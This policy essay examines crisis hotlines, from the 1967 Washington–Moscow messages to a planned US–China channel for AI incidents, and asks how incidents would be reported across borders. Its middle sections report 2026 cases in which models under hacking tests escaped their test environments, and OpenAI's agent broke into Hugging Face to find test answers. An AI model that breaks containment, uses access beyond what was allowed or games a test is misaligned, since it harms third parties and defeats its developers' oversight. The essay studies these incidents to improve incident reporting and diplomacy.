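These meetings are good evidence that both governments want to talk now, but poor evidence about how Beijing would treat a call after the next collision, because earlier periods of goodwill did not last long. The presidential line of 1998 went unanswered in 1999, and the new DTL played no part in the confrontation of 2009. The 2015 rules did not help with the drone a year later. Silence in 2022 followed the working group of 2020, and a cancelled meeting followed the thaw of November 2023 within a year. The agreements probably did not cause these failures. The two countries tend to negotiate after one crisis, and another usually comes within a year or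 two.

The memorandum's contents will matter more than its signing. The 2015 rules already cover how to request a call, when to reply and whom to offer as a substitute. A new text would make it more likely that an official with authority joins the call if it named officials who could discuss an incident without first asking permission, or set a deadline for a decision-maker to join. The negotiators should have good material to work from, because the 2015 rules direct both sides to review every proposed call once a year, including those that never took place.

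## Whether the message is understood and believed

Even if an official with authority comes to the phone, the call can fail on credibility, which requires the message to be genuine, understood and believed. Any of these requirements can fail on its own. In 2008 Pakistan's president understood and believed a threat that appeared to come from India but was not genuine. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter received and understood a genuine message from Moscow but did not believe it.

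### Exact words and rough translations

According to Simon and Simon's *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (2017), the DCL's designers also feared that a telephone call would lead to emotional outbursts, hasty decisions and mistranslations. With text in the sender's language, the recipient always has the exact words. This proved useful on 10 June 1967, when Kosygin threatened to act against Israel. According to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*, the US ambassador to Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, checked the Russian text in the White House Situation Room to confirm the words "including military" in the description of the threatened steps. If Moscow had sent only an English version, Thompson could not have told whether the phrase was Kosygin's or a translator's.

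Translation took little time. The State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* gives times for several of Kosygin's messages, shown here in Washington time.

| Date | Left Moscow | Reached US terminal | Reached Johnson | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 18:07 | 18:10 | 18:15 | 8 minutes |
| 7 June | 08:18 | 08:23 | 08:34 | 16 minutes |
| 10 June | 08:48 | 08:52 | 09:05 | 17 minutes |
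| 10 June | 09:44 | 09:52 | 10:05 | 21 minutes |
| 10 June | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 | 12 minutes |

These messages took an average of 15 minutes to reach the president, including about ten minutes for translation and delivery. Johnson first saw a quick sight translation. The official translation of the 7 June message was not ready until 57 minutes after the Russian text arrived. On 10 June, Johnson approved his first reply 25 minutes after reading Kosygin's threat, so Thompson had to check the Russian on the spot.

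Readers can mistake a message's tone even when they receive its exact words. Before Johnson's first message, the American operators asked their Moscow counterparts how to address Kosygin. They were told "Comrade Kosygin", and the message used it. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered if the president was making fun of them. Dobrynin guessed what had happened, and the mistake did no harm.

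Messages about AI could cause more serious confusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, said the two sides misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until they wrote down their definitions. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, his example is Americans saying "system" where the Chinese might say "platform". If Washington reported that "the system has failed", Beijing would need to know whether that meant one boat, the software on every boat or the network that controls them. Agreeing on vocabulary before a crisis would settle this.

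### What the 1967 messages changed

Johnson and Kosygin exchanged 19 messages during the war. The State Department's *Editorial Note* counts 20 because, according to Simon and Simon, the line also carried a copy of a telegram between the two foreign ministers.

On 6 June Johnson complained to Kosygin that the Soviet press was accusing the United States of taking part in the Israeli attack, and told him, "you know where our carriers are". American diplomats had already complained, with little effect. After Johnson's message, according to Simon and Simon, the Soviet leadership asked its own ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had joined the fighting. The ships reported that none had, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. Johnson's denial worked because Moscow could check it without trusting him. But Kosygin never told him the result, and Johnson was still complaining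 the next day.

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American surveillance ship, the USS *Liberty*, and killed 34 people. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to the ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack. His message is timed at 11:00. By 12:45 the State Department had a reply saying that Moscow had passed the news to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Thompson called this a very successful use of the line and said it made a big impression on the Russians. It is less clear whether the message prevented a clash. The American fleet commander had ordered his strike aircraft back about 20 minutes before it, and nobody knows what Soviet forces would have done without it.

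The exchange on 10 June was more difficult because the leaders disagreed about the facts. Johnson said Israel was stopping, and Kosygin replied that it was advancing on Damascus. The CIA director, Richard Helms, tried to find out who was right through friendly countries that still had embassies in Damascus. According to Thompson, most people in the Situation Room suspected that Kosygin was right. The tension eased after a televised Security Council session showed that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements.

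Johnson's replies that morning were calm. His order to the Sixth Fleet was the tougher signal, and Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines shadowing the fleet would tell Moscow at once that it had turned. The Soviets could check this signal themselves, as they could the denial of 6 June.

The hotline was less useful for negotiating. On the morning of 6 June, Johnson proposed a ceasefire with a withdrawal, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer. Moscow's instructions to its diplomats were moving more slowly than the leaders' messages, and in the meantime the Soviet ambassador in New York accepted a ceasefire without a withdrawal, which was worse for Moscow's allies. Thompson thought Washington would probably have agreed to the withdrawal.

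Later claims about the hotline go beyond these documents. Two weeks after the war, Johnson told Kosygin that their messages had helped to "alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon find this only partly true, since Moscow also used the line to play for time and to make threats. JTA's *'Reader's Digest' Reports Kosygin Hot Line Pressure on LBJ During Six-day War* (1968) repeats the magazine's claim that the line was used five times and that Moscow indicated it was ready to risk nuclear war. Five may be the number of days with messages, because the line carried none on 9 June, one of the war's six days. The nuclear claim is one possible reading of Kosygin's warning on 10 June.

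### Afghanistan and the 2016 election

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the line during the Cold War, but the 1967 messages are the only full set that scholars can easily consult. Some documents from 1979 are also public. On 28 December, as Soviet troops flew into Afghanistan, Carter sent Brezhnev a protest that called the invasion "a clear threat to the peace" and rejected Moscow's claim that the Afghan government had asked for the troops (Carter 1979, *Carter protests Soviet invasion of Afghanistan*).

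Brezhnev's answer reached the White House early the next morning, UPI (1979) reported. The Soviet leadership had approved the text, which is in the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting* (1979). Brezhnev insisted that Afghanistan had been asking for troops for almost two years, most recently on 26 December, and he objected to Carter's "immoderate tone". In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Carter said he knew the answer was not honest because the Soviet forces had brought with them the leader they then installed in Kabul. American officials had also counted at least 350 Soviet flights since Christmas Day. The hotline had quickly delivered a clear and authoritative answer, but Carter judged it by other evidence.

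In the interview, Carter recalled his message as an inquiry about Soviet intentions and the date of withdrawal, but the text opens with a warning. He also called it the sharpest message of his presidency, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, and that description fits the text better.

The evidence for the 2016 warning is much weaker. eNCA reports in a single sentence that President Barack Obama used the hotline to protest alleged Russian interference in the American election, and does not give the wording or any reply. The DCL may not have carried the message, since Miller lists a separate US–Russian cyber hotline dating from 2013. The episode is reasonable evidence that Washington still saw value in a formal warning, but not that Moscow changed its behaviour because of it.

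### The hoax call of November 2008

The best-documented case of a fake message being taken as genuine involved an ordinary telephone call, not a hotline. On 28 November 2008, two days after the terrorist attack on Mumbai began, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, phoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. Dawn reported that Zardari's staff skipped the usual checks and put the call through. Pakistan kept its air force on its highest alert for about a day, with armed fighter jets on patrol. The same man tried to reach the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, but American security checks stopped him.

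Dawn reported that Pakistan's information minister insisted staff had verified the call, because the caller ID showed an official number at India's foreign ministry. A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported investigators' explanation that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant using a hidden mobile phone in a Pakistani jail. They said he had first called Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari, and Indian officials had begun to check who he was. On this account, the call from the ministry's number was that check, and Pakistani officials took it as proof that the threat was real.

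Asking the supposed caller did not settle the matter immediately either. Mukherjee told Rice that he had not called Zardari. But on 1 December an official in his ministry told American diplomats that he had, then corrected herself two days later, according to The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. The American ambassador suspected that she had seen talking points prepared in case Zardari phoned, and had assumed the conversation took place.

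Zardari's staff skipped a procedure that required them to note the caller's number, consult the foreign ministry and a diplomatic mission, and then call back on the number he gave. The last step is weak because an impostor can give his own number. It is safer to call a number already on file. An officer could also have asked over the India-Pakistan military hotline whether the threat was real.

### When AI can imitate a voice or face

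Sheikh needed no special technology, but software can now imitate a particular official's voice and face. Recognising the person is therefore no longer a reliable check, which makes ordinary calls and video meetings riskier. On a hotline, an impostor would also need access to the equipment and its secret keys, so it makes more sense to authenticate the line than to rely on recognising the caller.

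Encryption alone does not ensure that a message arrives unaltered. For example, the DCL's original cipher combined the letter 10110 with the tape digits 01101 to give 11011. An attacker who guessed the letter could flip the third digit in transit, changing 11011 to 11111, without ever seeing the tape. The receiving machine would then recover 10010, a different letter. In principle, someone who knew the wording of a message could change "will not" to something else without breaking the cipher.

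An authentication code lets the receiver detect a forged or altered message. The sender's machine uses a secret key to compute a short number from the whole message, and the receiving machine repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a letter, the numbers will almost certainly differ. With a 64-bit code, a forger who has to guess the number has about one chance in 18 quintillion of getting it right.

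A valid code shows only that the message came from a terminal with the right key, not who was sitting there. In 1967 the Soviet side asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine, and had to trust the operators' answer. Sending a message by a second route makes impersonation harder. Washington also sent the news about the *Liberty* through the two embassies, so an impostor would have had to deceive the diplomats as well.

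Officials who talk by video could confirm the main points afterwards in an authenticated text message. This would also protect against a government dismissing a genuine but embarrassing recording as a fake.

### "It was the algorithm"

None of these measures shows that an authentic message is true. A sender has a reason to claim falsely that its action was an accident, because the claim can protect it from retaliation. Miller warns that a hostile government could use a hotline to mislead.

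DefenseScoop reported in 2024 that American and Chinese experts faced this problem in a tabletop exercise at their unofficial talks. In the scenario, an algorithmic error caused one fictional country's weapon to hit another's plane and kill the pilot. The participants concluded that, in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China, neither side would believe it was an accident. This account comes from one anonymous former American official, who said the organisers wanted to show that broad principles would not be enough. The exercise illustrates a real problem, but it is therefore weak evidence of how real leaders would react.

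Evidence makes a claim of accident more believable only if it is harder to produce after a deliberate attack than after a real accident. Suppose a Chinese general thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an American attack was an accident. An apology alone should not change his mind, because Washington would send one either way. But if Washington attaches evidence that it could produce in 80 per cent of real accidents and fake in only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks, the odds of an accident rise eightfold, from 1:4 to 2:1, or a 67 per cent chance. If better forgery tools let Washington fake the evidence in half of deliberate attacks, the chance rises to only 29 per cent.

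*Logs* are the most obvious evidence. They could show what the weapon's sensors detected, how its software classified the target and whether a person gave an order. But they would also reveal the sensors' range and what causes the software to make errors, which a rival could exploit in a war. The sender also controls the logs, so it could delete an order, invent sensor readings or run the real software on staged inputs to produce a convincing record of a mistake.

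The United States could make later edits to its boats' logs harder to hide by sending China a fingerprint of the logs every hour. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different string. China would learn almost nothing about the logs' contents from the fingerprints. After an incident, the United States could release the log for the relevant hour, and China could check it against the fingerprint it already held. The check would not show whether the log was false when the boat recorded it, and it would not cover entries made since the last fingerprint. China could, however, compare the log with its own radar tracks, much as Moscow compared Johnson's denial with reports from its ships.

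*Halting the system* is quicker to do and easier to see. Washington could order every weapon of the same type to stop or turn back while China watched. The halt would reveal where some of the weapons were and how fast they respond to orders, and it would weaken American forces while it lasted, which is part of what makes the signal persuasive. But a government could halt only the weapons its rival can see, or halt them all after a deliberate attack had achieved its purpose.

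*A joint review* could examine the wreckage, the software and the chain of orders. It would also expose the most secrets, and the former official doubted that either country would let the other lead an investigation into its military. The experts were instead working on common standards for investigations, including ways to assure the other side that a weapon would stay out of service until its owner had fixed the fault. A government risks nothing by offering a review if it can later delay it or hand over a different version of the software. The offer would be more credible if the two countries had already agreed who would take part, what they could inspect and by when.

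Even a believable explanation may not calm the other side. The former official recalled a Chinese participant suggesting, perhaps as a joke, that 75 per cent safety would be enough. If a military accepts such a standard, its claim that a pilot died by accident is easier to believe, but the pilot's government would have good reason to be angry that the standard was so low.

The runaway boat leaves no time for a review, and probably none to read logs carefully. By 02:30 Washington could send the boat's position and course, stop the rest of the swarm and tell Beijing that the patrol ship is free to disable the boat if it comes too close. A navy that was secretly testing Chinese defences would be reluctant to give that permission, since it could lose the boat and China could recover the software. But if the boat were cheap and carried nothing secret, the navy might consider the test worth the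 loss.

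## Whether an AI incident reaches the people who hold the line

Washington can warn Beijing about the runaway boat only if the boat's operators tell the Pentagon in time. With missiles, it is easy to assume this report will come, because armed forces own the missiles, an officer who launches one by mistake is already in the chain of command that leads to the hotline, and a rival's satellites can detect the launch within minutes.

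Private companies build and run most advanced AI systems. When one of these systems gains unauthorized access to a computer, nothing visible happens, and the company may find out days later from its logs. Even then, the company may not know which country the computer is in or who owns it.

### Five steps and one deadline

Suppose an American company's AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, damages a network in China. Someone at the company has to notice and convince managers who can decide how to respond. The company then has to contact a government office, where officials have to judge that the damage concerns another state. Then the people who hold the line have to write to Beijing. Of these steps, the main AI laws set a deadline only for the company's report to a government.

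| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear safety rules | Plant operators | 1 hour after declaring an emergency; 4 or 8 hours for lesser events |
| China's cyber incident measures (November 2025) | Network operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours |
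| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific deadlines for them. The Chinese deadlines are by far the shortest that could apply to an AI company. But they come from general cybersecurity rules written mainly for the owners of damaged networks, so a company whose agent damaged someone else's network might not have to report it.

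The United States has no federal equivalent. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary reporting hub at the federal standards agency, NIST, at an expected cost of $10–25 million a year. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a legal duty to report incidents to a federal agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. Congress had enacted neither proposal by early December 2026.

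The main difference between the nuclear and AI rules is when the deadlines start. An American plant operator must be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the instruments showing one, then alert state and local officials within another 15 minutes. The AI deadlines start only when the company discovers the incident or realises that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report.

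There is no deadline for any step after the company's report. Under SB 53, companies report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may forward the reports to the federal government but does not have to. The office handles emergencies such as wildfires and earthquakes, and one of its officials would have to recognize that a report about an AI model mattered to China, then find the right person in Washington. AI has no equivalent of the Early Notification Convention for nuclear accidents.

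### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The best-documented case of 2026 involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off. The models left the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The dates below come from *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai), *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone), and OpenAI's public statement (2026) and its updates.

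| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test have reached the open internet, and an internal OpenAI team notices |
| About 9 July | An agent tries to leave its test environment |
| 11–13 July | The agent breaks into Hugging Face, which detects and stops it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has hacked it, without knowing whose |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find signs in their logs that the agent was theirs |
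| About 20 July | The two companies speak for the first time; Hugging Face has already told the FBI |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that its models also used accounts on four other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical findings |

OpenAI said that the Reuters story by Satter and colleagues contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. In its own August report, the company conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which supports the story's main point. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, summarises the report more bluntly, saying that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

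Hugging Face, the victim, told the government first. OpenAI did not mention notifying any government in its statement of 21 July or its updates, although it may have done so privately. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable victim. It employs AI specialists and used its own AI models to reconstruct the attack. A hospital or a provincial water company might have noticed only that its files were missing, and would have called the local police.

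A shorter legal deadline would not have helped much, because the break-in ended on 13 July. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 18 July, Ortega's 24 hours would have run out on 19 July, New York's 72 hours on 21 July, the EU code's five days on 23 July and California's fifteen days on 2 August. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours, so even the one-hour rule for nuclear plants would have been useless if the hour began with OpenAI's discovery.

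Counted from 26 May instead, the fifteen days end on 10 June, a month before the break-in. A government office that knew in June that OpenAI's models were getting out of their test environment could have asked the company what it was doing about it, and had a contact there by July. But in late May there was apparently no serious harm to report.

### Reporting the near miss

SB 53 would not have covered the May warning and did not cover the July break-in. California decided that the break-in fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody. In August OpenAI itself asked the state to extend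 the law to incidents during training and testing, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It does not apply to research and testing on a model before the model goes on the market, and OpenAI describes the model that did most of the work as an internal prototype it never meant to release. A lawyer could argue that the Act still applies because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but a company under pressure would probably not volunteer that argument.

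Ortega proposes a definition of an incident that would include near misses. Before releasing a model, a company would write down its reasons for thinking the model does not threaten national security, and anything that later weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident. If OpenAI had written that its test environment kept models off the internet, the events of 26 May would have counted as an incident that same day, whether or not anyone had been harmed. But the proposal covers only models that are available to the public. Ortega notes that companies could write the same document for internal models, and after July 2026 that looks like the more urgent use.

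A definition this broad would produce many reports of minor incidents. Aviation and nuclear regulators accept this and employ people to sort the reports. A small office that received hundreds of reports a month might take days to find the one that mattered, so the delay would return at a later step.

News of an incident can also go to the wrong team because of how the company classifies it. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the case mainly as a security problem and only later as a problem with how its models pursue difficult tasks. A security team would naturally look for the vulnerability and fix it. Another government would most want to know whether the same model was behaving this way elsewhere, which requires a different investigation.

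### Anthropic, and a case in Australia

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. According to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models were taking part in hacking tests and had been told their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They broke into real systems and discounted the evidence that the systems were real.

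These cases show why detection is hard even for a company that keeps complete logs. In a hacking test, a record of a successful break-in looks like a good score, so someone has to notice that the server belongs to someone outside the test. At OpenAI, several tests often run at once and produce so much data that staff sometimes struggle to keep up, according to the people who spoke to Satter and colleagues.

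British government testers reported a further incident with a Claude model, separately from Anthropic's four. This is mildly encouraging for reporting, because a government body that tests models itself does not have to wait for the company to tell it about an incident.

The New York Times reported on an OpenAI breach in Australia on 23 September, two months after the company's first disclosure about Hugging Face. Between allies, such a delay is little more than embarrassing. The United States and Australia share intelligence every day, and nobody in Canberra would suspect an American attack. The same breach at a Chinese ministry would have immediately looked like espionage, and the American officials who had to deny it might not have known that it was an accident, or even that it came from an American company.

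### How serious is serious enough?

A government can decide in advance how likely harm must be before it sends a warning. If a missed warning would do 50 times as much damage as a needless one, sending is worthwhile once the chance that the warning is needed exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. An AI company bears all the embarrassment of a needless report but perhaps only a tenth of the damage from a missed one. Its ratio is therefore 5 to 1, and reporting is worthwhile for the company only when the chance that a report is needed exceeds 1 in 6, or about 17 per cent.

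This is the main reason to legally require companies to report incidents to their own government, with a low threshold, instead of relying on their judgement. The threshold for a message abroad should be higher, because a needless message to a rival does more harm than a needless report at home. It gives away information, and a rival that receives many trivial warnings may stop reading them carefully.

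Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Under SB 53, the theft is reportable as such only after it results in death or bodily injury. The EU code lists it as a serious cyber breach and allows five days to report it.

Whether to tell Beijing seems to depend on who stole the model. Warning Beijing about a criminal gang could help China protect its own networks, but if Chinese intelligence was responsible, a warning would reveal how much the investigators know. Investigators rarely identify a thief in the first few days, when a warning is most useful. A threshold based on what the model can do, such as whether it could help shut down a power grid, is easier to apply because officials can set it before a theft. I still expect Washington to say nothing if it suspects China.

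On 4 December 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers linked to Beijing were suspected of breaking into several US government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. According to the Croatian news site tportal, which relayed the story, American officials said the hackers used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and can target many organisations in quick succession. The Chinese embassy replied that China opposes hacking and the use of cybersecurity to smear the country. The FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, declined to comment.

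If the officials are right, this was misuse that threatened serious harm, so it counts as an AI incident in the broad sense. It is still a poor reason to use an AI incident channel. Artex apparently did what its users wanted, so Beijing would have no accident to explain. An American message would be an accusation that China had already denied in public, and it could go through an embassy. The channel would make more sense if the tool began to spread beyond its targets, for instance into hospitals, because then even the government behind it might want it stopped. A sensible threshold for using the channel would therefore be whether anyone still controls the system, with blame left for later.

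The case also shows a weakness on the American side. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that layoffs had depleted CISA's staff and that the agency had gone almost two years without a Senate-confirmed director. He belongs to the opposition, but if he is even partly right, a company's prompt report might go to an office without enough people to read it.

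### The Chinese ship

A mistaken intelligence report came closer to causing a military clash than any of the company cases. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the facts for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ten days later, on 28 September, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary in The Intercept, that few people seemed to care about the incident.

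In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, including details of its cargo list. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report, which went out across the military. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* adds that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

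Aircraft were in the air and a boarding party was getting ready when officials rechecked the report and found the error. They called off the operation, and the ship sailed on, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Neither of these accounts mentions a call to Beijing on any line, and as far as the public record shows, the Americans caught their own mistake.

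The report nearly led to a boarding. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war", but it is a guess that a boarding would have led to war. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The two governments argued for weeks, and inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. In 2026, AI seems to have sped up the process and made it easier for a guess to look like a finished report.

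An AI incident channel would probably have gone unused no matter how good it was, because until the last moment the commanders thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling. The report's format did not show that its central claim came from a chatbot, so they had no reason to think of an AI line. They might have asked about the cargo over the military line or through the embassy, but a commander who expects to catch a smuggler has a reason not to warn the smuggler's government.

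Analysts could note in an intelligence report which conclusions came from AI and who checked them, so that a commander knows what to doubt. CNN's sources said that no single set of rules governs how analysts use AI, and that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. The company laws do not require a military analyst to report anything.

Chinese analysts quoted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) took the episode as proof that the two countries need to work together on AI safety, but they learned of it from American journalists months later. If Chinese forces had seen the aircraft heading for the ship, a short message from Washington telling Beijing that the operation was over would have been worth the embarrassment. The case for telling Beijing is weaker if those forces had seen nothing, and few defence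 ministries would do it.

### Whether to wait for better reporting

One could argue that an AI hotline is of no use unless companies report incidents to their own governments. In July 2026, even officials with a perfect line to Beijing would have had nothing to report about OpenAI's agent until the 18th at the earliest, five days after the break-in ended. On this view, governments should make companies detect and report incidents before opening a hotline.

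Waiting for complete reporting rules before setting up an AI hotline could take a very long time. The Washington-Moscow hotline (DCL) went into service in 1963, but governments did not accept a general duty to report nuclear accidents across borders until 1986, after Chernobyl. Nobody thinks Washington and Moscow should have waited those 23 years to set up their hotline. SB 53 was less than seven months old when the Hugging Face case revealed a gap in it, and legislators will probably discover the next gap through another case.

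Waiting for the company that caused an incident to report it can also lose time, because the victim may know first. Hugging Face knew by 13 July that something had attacked it and said so publicly on 16 July, when OpenAI still did not know that the agent was its own. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have asked over an AI channel on 13 July whether the agent was American. Washington could then have asked the few companies capable of building it to search their logs, and might have had an answer days before OpenAI found out by itself.

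Using the line for an AI incident requires much less than a mature reporting system. An office in Washington needs a night-time number for each leading AI company, and each company needs someone with the authority to open the logs at 03:00. The companies could agree to this without a new law. China would need the same arrangement with its own developers, and its four-hour rule for network operators suggests that its officials are used to demanding quick answers.

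## What is known of the US–China channel for AI incidents

Even if AI companies reported every incident quickly, officials in Washington would still need a channel for telling Beijing. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set one up. As of 5 December, ten weeks later, neither had announced that the channel was open. The agreement contains only one sentence about it.

### From Geneva to New York

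American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not produce a channel. The foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Antony Blinken, had agreed beforehand to hold them, as one of five points listed by VOV World. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology governance, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had used climate talks in the past.

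The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a channel for AI incidents. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the talks would probably be held before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

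Trade negotiators had by then taken over from the diplomats. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a practical reason was that the trade teams' frequent meetings had given them the steadiest contact between the two governments.

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, talked for eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. They proposed a system for notifying each other of AI threats to national security. As Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes it, one government could warn the other about a rogue AI anywhere in the world, or explain that an autonomous system's action was not an attack. Bessent then told CNBC that the plan included an emergency hotline, but that the two sides still hoped to start discussing its protocols. He expected officials to meet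 again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, suggests that the channel resulted from the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, which CNN had revealed two days before the New York meeting. It acknowledges that neither government has linked the two. The timing makes a link plausible, but officials had been planning the September talks since July at the latest, so the CNN story can't explain why they met. At most, it helped put a hotline on the agenda.

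China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry was counting only talks under the new arrangement, which makes the AI talks part of the trade consultations, so it left out the earlier talks in Geneva.

### The two texts

On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the Washington summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI. The White House published one a few hours later, in a fact sheet released late that Friday night, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese text followed on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on AI, and Xinhua's *China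 and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) carries the full Chinese list, in which AI is item seven.

| | White House | China's English text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Its name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
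| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |
| What it is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The two governments describe the dialogue differently. Washington could call it "established" because Bessent and He had just held a session of it. Both governments describe the channel with a verb that commits them to future work, so neither text is evidence that a line existed in September.

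The difference over dates affects whether anyone can say that the governments missed a deadline. A meeting in October would have fit the American wording but not the Chinese. A meeting on 27 November would fit the Chinese wording, but would be late if "by November" means before the month begins. On 28 September, the commerce ministry gave a version that fits most readings, saying the next dialogue would take place before the end of November (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The Taiwanese news site UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had agreed only on the fourth quarter of the year, which would give them until 31 December.

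"SI" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", without adopting the term. The difference is harmless in ordinary use, but it could matter in a message that someone has to translate at 03:00. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people, and a Chinese duty officer who took the word in that sense might be confused by a US message that used it for a software fault on a boat.

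The larger gap concerns the word "incident", which both texts use. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the fact sheet does not define it. Before the summit, the American proposal had covered incidents that count as threats to national security. The published sentence omits that limit, so the channel could in principle carry anything from a stolen model to a chatbot's mistake. The negotiators may have dropped the limit on purpose or left it for later.

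American officials also set limits on the talks almost immediately. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CBS News reported that Trump told reporters the United States was well ahead of China in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". Although neither man was talking about the hotline, an official who has heard the president say this may hesitate to send China a convincing account of why an American system failed, because it would reveal something about how the system works.

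### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent returned to the subject at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. News outlets then gave at least four different accounts of how far the channel had progressed.

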